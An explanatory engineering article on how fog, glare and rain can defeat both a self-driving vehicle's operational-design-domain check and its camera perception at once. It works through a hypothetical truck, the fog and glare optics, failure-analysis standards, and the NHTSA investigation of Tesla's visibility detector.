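# Common-cause failure between operational design domain sensing and task perception

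## What a domain check does and how it can fail with perception

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more functions fail for one reason, either a condition that affects them all or a part they share. It matters most where one function exists to catch the failure of another, as the domain check does for task perception in an automated vehicle. Task perception consists of the sensors and software that find the road, vehicles and people for the driving task. The domain check decides at runtime whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as weather, light, road type and speed, in which its makers designed it to work safely. Fog can degrade task perception and mislead the domain check at the same time.

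An ODD is first defined in a document. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles and includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits among the conditions of an ODD. The draft taxonomy in ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) lists rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination, but does not cover how to monitor them. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) wrote that existing work did not quantify the ODD or offer a general way to monitor it for systems that learn from data.

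*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how more recent research has turned the ODD from a static description into an input for decisions on the road. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as ensuring that current conditions, as measured by the vehicle's own sensors, satisfy the specification. It adds that the measurement techniques remain largely unstandardised. The definition is sensible, but it makes monitoring depend on sensors that have to work in the conditions they measure, such as fog.

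### One drive into fog

A hypothetical driverless truck runs at 80 km/h on a motorway between two depots. Its ODD requires a meteorological optical range (the path length over which a light beam falls to 5% of its original strength) of at least 200 metres. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a neural network that detects vehicles and people. A second network uses the same images to check whether visibility meets this requirement. In clear air, both networks give correct results.

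Then the truck enters a fog bank and the optical range drops to 80 metres, which puts the truck outside its ODD. The domain check should report this, and the vehicle should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a safe condition. But suppose the developers trained the visibility network on clear days and light mist, and it labels the flat grey image as an overcast sky. It then reports "inside", which is a missed exit. The task perception network, working from the same image, detects a stationary car only at 40 metres, but the truck needs about 60 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. A missed exit that coincides with a dangerous task perception error is a joint failure. The US investigation of Tesla's visibility detector concerns this pairing.

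Nothing in this truck has broken. Fog and glare affect equipment that is working properly, whereas a dirty lens or failed hardware is a condition of the vehicle that cleaning or repair removes. The European Commission accordingly puts fog and glare under operational safety, which covers hazards without a system fault, and malfunctions under functional safety.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a similar case, automated trucks on a hub-to-hub route whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. It breaks the safety argument into three claims: the system determines the relevant conditions correctly, it compares them with the permitted ones and correctly classifies an exit from the ODD, and that classification leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. Comparing a snowfall rate with a limit is easy to do in software, but determining the rate correctly is a perception problem, with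 the usual difficulties.

The same paper treats ODD exits as inevitable in open traffic, so keeping the truck off the road on bad days is not enough. If the system misses heavy snow too often, the truck will encounter weather it cannot tolerate without triggering the manoeuvre. The paper therefore suggests tracking the false-negative rate of snowfall detection in service. Practitioners have asked for something similar. Several of those interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) identified ODD exit detection as a separate function, and the study notes that ODD detection needs a statement of what to detect and how accurately.

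### Why the check has to run on the road

Nobody can show that the truck is safe in every condition the world might produce. What engineers can show is conditional: if the visibility is at least 200 metres, and the brakes deliver a certain force, and so on, then the truck stops short of obstacles. Computer scientists call this form assume-guarantee reasoning. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, write the contract as $A \Rightarrow G$, where $A$ is the assumption about the environment and $G$ the guarantee about the system. Developers can verify before deployment that the guarantee follows from the assumption. They cannot verify the assumption itself, because it concerns an environment that the system has yet to enter. So they add a monitor, and the contract becomes

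$$(A \Rightarrow G) \land (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm}).$$

Either the guarantee applies or an alarm sounds. The domain check is this monitor, for those assumptions that the ODD states.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell out what carries a proof over to the road. Let $m$ be the model that the engineers analysed and $x$ the offline material they used, such as training data. Let $w$ be the real vehicle, $e$ the conditions it meets, and $u$ all four together. With $\hat{G}$ for the guarantee about the model and $G$ for the guarantee about the vehicle,

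$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G).$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". A proof about the model carries over to the truck when the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world. When the assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer covers the truck. The formula requires $A$ to be true, but the truck has only the check's report that it is. In a missed exit, the check makes the dangerous error of reporting that $A$ is true when it is false.

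Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They found that the papers frequently underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception, which are the assumptions that fog violates.

Much of the safety case for a road vehicle is a structured argument backed by test evidence, with formal proof only in places, but it depends on the operational design domain (ODD) just as a proof does. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety claims are relative to the ODD and that nobody may assume the guarantees hold outside it. They add that recognising when the vehicle has left the ODD is not simple in a complex environment. Their examples of runtime data drifting away from training data include fog or rain heavier than the designers anticipated.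 More verification before launch does not remove the need for a domain check because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues, verification rests on design-time assumptions and designers cannot anticipate every state of the environment.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that traditional safety monitors supervise the system's decisions and often rely on perception being correct. A monitor that compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle cannot help if perception has failed to detect that obstacle. The perception network's own confidence score is also a poor substitute for a domain check, because networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

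A cleverer option is to put the assumption on perception itself. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, derives the weakest condition that the perception network must meet for the whole system to be safe, and checks the network's outputs against it at runtime. This ties the alarm more closely to what the controller needs than a visibility limit does. But the monitor relies on the network's estimates, and if fog makes the network miss a stationary car, those estimates could look very much like the ones for an empty road.

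### Four combinations of check and perception

Once the truck is in the fog, the domain check either detects that the truck has left its operational design domain or misses it, and task perception either still works correctly or makes a dangerous error.

| Vehicle outside its ODD | Task perception works | Task perception makes a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Check right: reports "outside" | The truck stops, though it might have driven on without harm | The check starts the stop that perception's error made necessary |
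| Check wrong: reports "inside" | Missed exit, no immediate harm | Joint failure |

Joint failure is the dangerous case because the truck continues at 80 km/h with a wrong picture of the road and nothing to make it slow down. If only perception fails, the check can still stop the truck, and if only the check fails, perception still finds the stationary car. Even when the check catches a perception error, it must report the error while perception still works well enough to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

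Missing an ODD exit can be unsafe even when perception still works, which is a reason not to count it as a success. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle outside its ODD that can still perform the driving task but could no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an error then occurs, a safe stop may depend on luck. Missed exits can happen repeatedly near a boundary. If a vehicle's ODD requires humidity below 90% and the humidity hovers around that level, the vehicle may cross the boundary many times without detecting any of the crossings.

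In clear air, by contrast, the check can err only by a false alarm, reporting "outside" while the vehicle is inside the ODD, and perception can fail even when the check is correct. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign so rare in the training images that the network never learns it. The sign is inside the ODD, so the domain check isn't meant to catch that error.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) call false alarms safe and missed alarms, which for a domain check are missed exits from the domain, unsafe. They therefore measure a monitor's error as the largest amount by which its stated confidence in an assumption exceeds the frequency with which the assumption holds, so only overconfidence counts against it. For a truck, though, false alarms are not entirely safe. An unnecessary stop on a motorway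 has its own risks, and an operator who experiences many of them will want to loosen the threshold.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, score monitors on three quantities. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous inputs that the monitor filters out, residual hazard is the proportion that it lets through, and availability cost is the proportion of safe inputs that it wrongly rejects. An input is dangerous if the perception model gets it wrong. In the table's terms, joint failure adds to the residual hazard, as it should. But a correct report of "outside" adds to the availability cost if perception gets the input right, and a missed exit under the same condition adds to neither. These quantities are good measures of protection against perception errors, but judging whether the check can recognise the boundary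 also requires counting all missed exits, including those where perception gets the input right.

### The circularity

Suppose the truck's developers validate the visibility network on a year of driving, all of it inside the ODD because that is where the truck may drive. The network reports "inside" throughout, and the developers record no errors. This test measures the false alarm rate, but it cannot measure missed exits because those happen only outside the ODD. A check with no sensor that always reported "inside" would get the same score.

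The vehicle relies on the claim that if the check reports "inside", the vehicle is inside the ODD. This is equivalent to the claim that if the vehicle is outside, the check reports "outside", so only cases outside the ODD could refute it. Let $D$ be the conditions in the ODD and $V$ the conditions in which evidence shows that the check works. If $V$ lies within $D$, one may trust the check only when the vehicle is in $D$, which is what the check was supposed to establish. To avoid this circularity, $V$ must extend past the boundary of $D$.

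How far beyond the limit the check must work depends on how the vehicle gets there. If the fog thickens slowly, the truck first meets an optical range of 190 metres, then 180. A check that works in a narrow band beyond the limit will detect the exit before the dense fog arrives, provided that the truck then stops and no later report of "inside" cancels the stop. A vehicle skips that band if it meets a fog bank behind a hilltop, faces low sun at the end of a tunnel, or starts its journey in dense fog. In these cases the check must work in the worst conditions the vehicle can reach in one step, where the camera may well provide almost no information.

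Sokolsky and colleagues describe a software version of the same problem. Their example program adds up travel distance from a stream of GPS points, each on its own line, and the monitor receives the data through the program's input library. In one version, the library reads a line at a time and takes the first three numbers. If the data arrive without line breaks, the library delivers the first point and drops the rest. The program then computes a wrong distance, but the monitor raises no alarm because the one point it received was valid. The library caused the error and also removed the evidence of it. The camera plays the same role in a camera-based domain check. One alternative in the paper is to instrument the library, so that the monitor receives the data before anything has altered them.

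### Redundancy and independence

Engineers usually respond to an unreliable function by adding another channel, which is a complete path from a physical signal to a decision, including the sensor, mounting, software and computer. A system with more than one channel has redundancy, and its channels are independent if the failure of one gives no information about whether another has failed. The truck has two networks, so loosely speaking it has some redundancy, but it has very little independence because both networks depend on the same light through the same windscreen.

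Neither function's error rate alone reveals whether their failures are independent. Suppose the truck drives into fog a hundred times. Perception makes a dangerous error on ten of those drives, and on ten the check fails to detect that the truck has left its operational design domain. If the failures are independent, both should occur on about one drive. If the same ten fog banks cause both networks to fail, both failures occur on ten drives, but each network's own error rate is the same in both cases.

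Assuming independence makes the calculations easier. Ruchkin and colleagues combine the confidence in several assumptions into one confidence in the guarantee, treating the assumptions as conditionally independent. They acknowledge this and name copulas, mathematical functions that describe how quantities vary together, as a way to model the dependence. Their test systems were a mountain car and an underwater vehicle. An assumption of this kind would fail for a domain check and a perception function that sense through the same windscreen, because the bad weather that the check is meant to detect would impair both.

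Independence is also not enough by itself, as an experiment by Dario and colleagues illustrates. They built monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, and a position within a defined approach cone. Because the dataset held no weather information, their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, which in service would come from instruments such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors. They then added artificial fog and other corruptions to 2,212 test images at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. Such a monitor would miss real fog too, even though its instruments are separate from the camera and unimpaired by fog, because fog does not change an aircraft's position or attitude.

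## Tracing the causes that the check and perception share

Engineers look for shared causes with a dependent-failure analysis, which examines anything that could make two functions fail together when the safety argument relies on one of them still working. *Functional Safety Analysis*, a page from the certification company UL, divides dependent failures into common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one function's failure causes the other's. For example, if the truck's visibility network used task perception's list of vehicles, a car missing from that list could also distort the visibility estimate. The truck's designers need to look for such cascades as well as for common causes like fog.

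For a domain check, the analysis has five steps:

1. Draw both channels from the physical signal to the decision.
2. List every element that appears in both.
3. List the conditions that act on each shared element.
4. Mark whether each condition pushes the check towards "outside" or towards "inside".
5. Mark whether it affects the check before, with or after the loss of perception.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, a trade article on chip design, recommends combining top-down and bottom-up analysis. For the truck, top-down analysis means starting from the joint failure and identifying what could have caused it. Bottom-up analysis means starting from a cause, such as fog, and tracing its effects through both channels. The bottom-up analysis can reveal failures that nobody thought of during the top-down analysis.

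### Drawing the two channels

Light from a stationary car passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the image sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor, which turns raw pixel values into a picture. In the truck, both networks receive that picture, so their channels separate only in software. They may share the first stage of the software too, because developers often save computing time by giving two functions one backbone network (the early layers that turn an image into features).

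| Shared element | How it can mislead both functions |
|---|---|
| Air | Fog, rain and spray reduce contrast before the light reaches the truck |
| Windscreen | Drops, dirt, condensation and scratches blur the image or scatter light across it |
| Lens | Light from a low sun spreads over the rest of the image |
| Exposure control | A bright sky shortens the exposure and leaves the road dark |
| Image signal processor | Contrast enhancement makes a foggy scene look clearer than it is |
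| Backbone network | Fog and an overcast sky produce nearly the same features |
| Training labels | Annotators cannot mark a car they cannot see, and may judge the weather from the same image |
| Computer | An overload delays or stops both functions |

Training labels are easy to overlook as a shared cause because they are not in the vehicle. Suppose an annotator labelling images of dense fog leaves out a barely visible car. Perception then learns to treat the road as empty, and a test against the same labels will not count the missing car as an error. If the annotator also marked the image "overcast", the visibility network learns to mistake dense fog for overcast weather. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the approach behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic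 jams at up to 60 km/h. In their worked example, developers train the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and check the training and evaluation tools for errors. Separate datasets would help the truck less, since both of its networks would still receive the same degraded image.

A tree diagram organised by function can hide how often one sensor recurs. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) breaks a lane-keeping system down into its functions and their data sources. The forward camera appears under lane marking recognition, traffic sign recognition, the location and relative speed of other vehicles, and the vehicle's estimate of its own speed. Road condition instead relies on a rain sensor, an acoustic road monitor and wheel-speed monitors. An analyst who reads the tree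 upwards, from the camera to everything that depends on it, will find most of the shared elements.

Their hazard analysis also records causes, but each row of its table covers only one function and one deviation. Fog could appear under "pedestrian missed" and again in a row for the domain check, with nothing to connect the two entries. Sorting the finished table by cause is an easy way to find such pairs.

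Some conditions affect perception but need not affect the check. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri simulated a camera whose forward detection range fell from 204.8 metres by day to 135.0 metres in an unlit night scene. From the UN rules for automated lane keeping, they derive a required range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h, so their example system is not allowed to drive at that speed at night. A check for this limit needs only a clock and the vehicle's position, which darkness does not affect, but these cannot reveal whether there is fog.

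### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets requirements for analyzing dependent failures (ISO, 2018). But the standard concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and expressly excludes their nominal performance, so it covers an overloaded computer that stops both networks but not a working camera in fog.

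That case falls under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which gives guidance on hazards from insufficient specification or performance. The standard has one clause on sensors and actuators and another on whether the system's response to a triggering condition is acceptable. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is an existing weakness. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives weather and glare as examples of triggering conditions. In the truck, fog activates two insufficiencies at once, one in perception and one in the visibility network.

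ISO 21448 covers weather, but the established method for analysing shared causes is in the other standard. ISO 21448 does recommend related methods, including analyses of functional dependencies and of the architecture with its redundancies. It also recommends an analysis of "common triggering conditions", but Conrad and Schildbach take "common" to mean familiar from earlier projects and the literature, rather than shared by two functions. On their reading, a supplier could complete that analysis without asking whether fog disables both the truck's perception and the check.

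Their case study shows another way to miss a shared cause. They analyse a trajectory planner separately, assuming it receives accurate information about the road surface, weather and lighting every 50 milliseconds. That is reasonable for a study of a planner. But if the perception team assumes that the domain check is accurate, and the team behind the check assumes that perception works, both analyses can be correct even though neither includes the joint failure. Someone therefore has to be responsible for analysing the check and perception together.

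Werling and colleagues treat faults and performance limits in one framework, partly because they found that separate frameworks duplicate work and can leave gaps in responsibility. They write that technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults. For performance limits, they say that using sensors that work on different principles can often minimise the influence of common factors but cannot entirely eliminate it. This seems right for weather, since the check and perception still sense through the same air even if each has its own computer and sensors.

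### Fog and the loss of contrast

Fog does two things to the light on its way to the camera. It removes some of the light coming from the car, and it scatters daylight into the same line of sight. For uniform fog in daylight, a surface of brightness $L_0$ at distance $d$ appears to the camera with brightness

$$L(d) = L_0 e^{-sd} + L_f\,(1 - e^{-sd}),$$

where $s$ is the extinction coefficient (the rate at which fog removes light from a beam, per metre of path) and $L_f$ is the brightness of the fog itself. As the distance grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches $L_f$, so that everything takes on the grey of the fog. If $C_0$ is the contrast between the car and the fog behind it when seen from close up, the contrast at distance $d$ is

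$$C(d) = C_0 e^{-sd}.$$

The meteorological optical range $V$ is defined by $e^{-sV} = 0.05$, so $s = \ln 20 / V$, or about $3/V$. If $V$ is 100 metres, $s$ is about 0.030 per metre, and about 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, 9% at 80 metres, and 5% at 100 metres.

At the truck's stopping distance of 60 metres, 41% of the contrast remains when visibility is at the ODD limit, and 11% in the fog bank. The formula alone cannot predict whether a particular network will find the car at 11%, because detection also depends on the car's colour, sensor noise and the training data. A dark grey car with an initial contrast of 50% would differ from the fog by only about 5%.

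At night the loss is worse for an unlit object, because light from the headlamps has to travel out and back. The surviving fraction is then $e^{-2sd}$, which is 5% at 50 metres in fog with a 100-metre optical range. The fog also reflects headlamp light into the lens.

For the domain check, the difficulty is that the camera records $C$ while the check needs $s$. Low contrast may mean fog, but it may also mean a pale car in front of a pale wall. Two similar objects at known distances resolve the ambiguity. If two identical lane markings at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ show contrasts $C_1$ and $C_2$ against the fog, then

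$$s = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

Markings at 20 and 50 metres whose contrasts differ by a factor of 2.5 imply an optical range of about 98 metres. This estimate works only while the camera can make out the farther marking. In dense enough fog it cannot, and a careless design then fails in the worst direction, treating thicker fog as stronger evidence of clear air. If the check averages the contrast of the objects perception has found, thickening fog removes the distant, faded objects from the list and leaves the nearby ones. At 10 metres, even fog with an optical range of 80 metres leaves 69% of the contrast, so the average may rise as the fog thickens.

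### Glare

A low sun can leave parts of a camera image saturated or too dark. Each pixel collects charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a maximum, at which it saturates. A white van in front of the sun then gets the same value as the sky around it, and no later processing can recover the difference. Exposure control can shorten the exposure to protect the bright region, but this brings the signal from the shaded side of the road closer to the sensor's noise level. Molloy and McDermid note that cameras, unlike human eyes, perform poorly in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, and that makers usually respond by combining several exposures and adding other kinds of sensor.

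The other effect is scattered light. Dust, scratches and reflections between the glass surfaces spread some of the sunlight over parts of the image where there is no sun, and can do so even when the sun is just outside the frame. If this adds a brightness $L_v$ to a region whose own brightness is $L$, contrast in that region falls by the factor

$$\frac{L}{L + L_v}.$$

Stray light four times as bright as the road reduces contrast to a fifth of its original value. Software can subtract stray light that is spread evenly across the image, but not the random noise that comes with it. How much light scatters depends on the optics and how clean they are. Eichenseer and colleagues mention that cameras from two vendors respond differently to sun glare, so a test of one camera is weak evidence of how its replacement will respond.

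Scattered light lowers the contrast of near and distant objects by the same factor if they are equally bright, whereas fog lowers the contrast of distant objects more. The two-marking method for fog would therefore cancel out the effect of scattered light. The check would correctly report a long optical range even though perception had lost most of the contrast in the image. A good fog check does not cover glare, so an ODD that limits visibility needs a separate limit for low sun.

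### Rain, drops and spray

"Heavy rain" covers at least three optical problems, including two caused by drops in the air. These drops scatter light as fog does, but because raindrops are larger and sparser, a given amount of water removes far less light as rain than as fog. Drops close to the camera also appear as bright streaks.

Each drop on the windscreen is a small lens, far out of focus, that smears a patch of the image until the wiper removes it. The number of drops depends on the truck's speed, the wiper and the state of the glass as well as the rainfall. A pedestrian can disappear behind a drop and reappear after the next wiper stroke. Molloy and McDermid added the guideword "intermittent" to their hazard analysis for this pattern.

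Spray is water that tyres throw up from the road. It hangs behind other vehicles, where the perception system needs a clear view, and can continue after the rain has stopped. If the ODD limits only the rate of rainfall, a truck in dense spray after a shower is inside its ODD, and a check that returns "inside" is correct. The fault is in the definition of the ODD, so improving the check cannot fix it. ISO 21448 calls this kind of fault an insufficiency of specification.

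Rain also affects functions that don't involve the camera. Werling and colleagues point out that it shortens detection distances and lowers road friction, so late detections coincide with long stopping distances. A model that treats the two as independent could therefore underestimate the risk. If a wet road cut the truck's braking from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², it would need about 93 metres to stop instead of 60. In another of their examples, a system detects a failure of steering control and then brakes to a standstill. A slippery road impairs both steering and braking, so the vehicle may collide even though the system detected the failure. The drawing of the domain check should therefore include the brakes that have to respond to its alarm.

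### Combinations of causes

Low sun and a few drops on the windscreen may each be harmless alone, but together they can cover the image with bright blurs. A list of single conditions will omit this combination. Possenti and colleagues reviewed the literature on faults in cameras, lidar and radar. They found that earlier surveys and test tools had given combined faults little attention, and made them a separate category.

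Werling and colleagues illustrate the point with data simulated from a known formula. They tested which of four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane. When they changed one factor at a time, over 100 runs, they found no significant effect of the vehicle's orientation. When they tried all 16 combinations, over 96 runs, they found both that effect and its interaction with the speed of the approaching car. In the formula, the two effects cancel exactly at the low speed used as the baseline in the first design. A test programme that examines glare only on a clean windscreen could miss an effect of glare in the same way.

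They also advise keeping a weak factor in the model if it influences several channels. An analysis of perception alone might leave out light condensation because it shortens detection range by only a few metres. It should be included if it also makes the visibility network slightly more likely to report "inside".

### The direction and timing of a shared cause

A camera-based check shares many causes of failure with perception, but it can still be useful, because a shared cause defeats the check only if it pushes the check towards "inside". Suppose a plastic bag covers the lens. Perception loses everything and the visibility network receives a black image. The cause is completely shared, but if the check treats a black image as "outside", the dependence helps, because the check raises the alarm exactly when perception fails. Werling and colleagues make the corresponding statistical point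 that neglecting a dependency can make a risk estimate too optimistic or too conservative.

Most checks compute a score and report "outside" when it passes a threshold, so engineers can find out which way degradation moves the score by degrading recordings in steps and plotting the score against severity. For the first round, they could use software from Possenti and colleagues that degrades camera images in 41 ways at four levels of severity. The published examples are illustrations, not measurements of any detector, and artificial fog may lack whatever makes a network fail in real fog, so a favourable result would need confirmation on the road.

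Engineers should track the check's score from the ODD limit to the worst condition that the truck can reach, because the score can reverse direction as conditions worsen. The score of the truck's visibility network correctly rises as mist forms, but it falls again in dense fog, which the network misclassifies as an overcast sky. Engineers who tested only in mist would write "outside" in the analysis, which would be wrong for dense fog.

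Timing decides how much perception remains for the stop. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes analysis software that lets engineers specify whether a common cause produces its faults simultaneously or in a cascade with time limits. For a domain check, the combinations of direction and timing have quite different consequences:

- A push towards "outside" before perception degrades is the good case, since the truck can stop while it still sees the road.
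- A push towards "outside" with or after the loss of perception still triggers the stop, but the truck has to carry it out half blind.
- A push towards "inside" before the loss disables the check while everything else seems normal, and nothing reveals this until perception fails too.
- A push towards "inside" at the same moment as the loss gives no warning either, unless the check had already reported the milder conditions on the way in.
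- A push towards "inside" after an alarm does harm only if the new report can cancel the stop, which designers can prevent by making the alarm permanent until the truck has stopped.

At 80 km/h the truck covers 22 metres a second, so if the optical range falls from 200 to 80 metres over 100 metres of road, the change takes 4.5 seconds. Developers often make a check wait for several consistent readings to avoid false alarms. A check that waits five seconds would report the exit when the truck was already in dense fog. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² would then take another 11 seconds and 123 metres, while perception would detect stationary cars at only 40 metres.

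### A worked table for a camera-only truck

Suppose the camera is the truck's only sensor for its surroundings, and the ODD also excludes rainfall above 10 mm/h and a sun within 10 degrees of the camera's line of sight. The visibility network checks all three limits from the image and averages its result over five seconds. The entries for direction and timing are predictions based on the optics and on the network's training on clear days and light mist. The engineers would have to confirm each one on recordings.

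| Condition | Loss in task perception | Push on the check | When the check responds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog that thickens over several minutes | Distant vehicles fade first | "Outside", while the fog still resembles the training mist | Before the loss | Useful warning, if later reports cannot cancel it |
| Fog bank behind a hilltop, optical range 80 m | Stationary car found only at 40 m | "Inside", because the flat image resembles an overcast sky | With the loss | Joint failure |
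| Low sun in the frame, large saturated area | Vehicles in front of the sun vanish | Probably "outside", because a large white patch is easy to recognise | After the loss, because of averaging | Alarm, but the stop begins with part of the road unseen |
| Low sun just outside the frame, scattered light | Contrast falls across much of the image | "Inside", because the image looks like a bright, clear day | With the loss | Joint failure |
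| Heavy rain, drops on the windscreen | Vehicles disappear and reappear | "Outside" on smeared images, "inside" after each wiper stroke | With the loss | Missed exit if clear images dominate the average |
| Sudden cloudburst, dense rain in the air | Distant vehicles fade within seconds | "Outside", because streaks are visible | After the loss, because of averaging | Late alarm, and a longer stop on the wet road |
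| Spray after the rain has eased below 10 mm/h | Vehicles ahead vanish in the spray | "Inside", which is correct | No exit to report | Perception error inside the ODD, which needs a limit on spray |

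## The US investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

US regulators are investigating real crashes that resemble the hypothetical truck's joint failure in fog. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust involving Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance software. NHTSA is concerned that the software's visibility detector failed to detect these conditions or warned the driver too late. The agency has not found a defect.

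Despite its name, FSD is a partial (Level 2) automation system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, expressed concern that Tesla was encouraging drivers to rely on FSD too much.

Tesla's detector alerts a driver, who also decides when to use FSD, whereas the truck stops itself when its domain check reports "outside". NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. NHTSA's documents mention no visibility limit like the truck's 200 metres, so Tesla's detector warns of poor camera visibility without comparing the weather with a stated limit. It still serves as a domain check because it has to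 detect the conditions in which nobody should rely on the driving software.

### From radar to a degradation detector

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Without radar, glare or fog could degrade every sensor that FSD uses to see the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, records that Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" when it began the move to cameras alone. New and existing cars received the system as a software update.

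The public documents do not describe the detector's inputs. Since FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla calls two versions of the detector "Vision Failsafe", the detector very probably works from camera images. It is unknown whether it also shares a backbone network or training labels with task perception.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers remove and darkness that the headlamps overcome do not count. This definition sets the boundary by the effect on perception rather than by optical range, which describes the air. Perception is therefore already impaired whenever the detector should respond, and if the detector misses the condition, an obstacle is enough to cause a joint failure.

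NHTSA has also narrowed the alleged defect. In November 2024, it was a failure of FSD as a whole to detect reduced visibility fully or respond to it appropriately. By March 2026, it was a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The later version drops perception and covers only the check on it. The narrower framing is fair because every camera performs poorly in dense enough fog, and the driver can compensate only if the car warns them in time.

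### Nine crashes and an unknown number of others

The investigation began with four crashes, described in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the site CarComplaints. A 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and three Model 3 cars crashed, one allegedly causing an injury. By March 2026 NHTSA had listed nine incidents, including the one death. On 18 March it upgraded the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, with the 2025 and 2026 model years now included. The estimate covers all cars with FSD, whether or not they have failed.

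In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency joins these two failures with "and/or" and does not report how many crashes involved each. The difference matters to a designer because a late alert means the system eventually detected the problem, so a lower threshold or less averaging might give the driver more time. If the system never detected the problem, the designer needs to find out whether the image contained any usable sign of it.

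The clearest evidence of joint failure comes from additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, though it does not say how many. They happened in similar environments, and again the detector either missed the degraded state or did not alert the driver early enough. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The number of cases may grow. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)), and in March 2026 it asked for data on eight (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)). Tesla's cover letters do not show how many of these happened in poor visibility. The engineering analysis will also examine six recent incidents that the agency calls potentially related.

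There may be further crashes that nobody has identified. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. Owners are unlikely to report any such crashes, because a driver who hits a car in low sun may not know that the system should have warned them. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints.

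A faulty detector can also cause its own failures to be undercounted. If engineers search their records for crashes in which the car registered poor visibility, they will find the late alerts but leave out every crash in which the detector missed the condition entirely. NHTSA's 2024 definition of a relevant crash mentioned conditions that the vehicle detected or that consumers alleged. The 2026 definition adds conditions identified in a later assessment, which helps to include the missed cases.

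### What Tesla's update suggests about the cause

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it. This is a much weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes.

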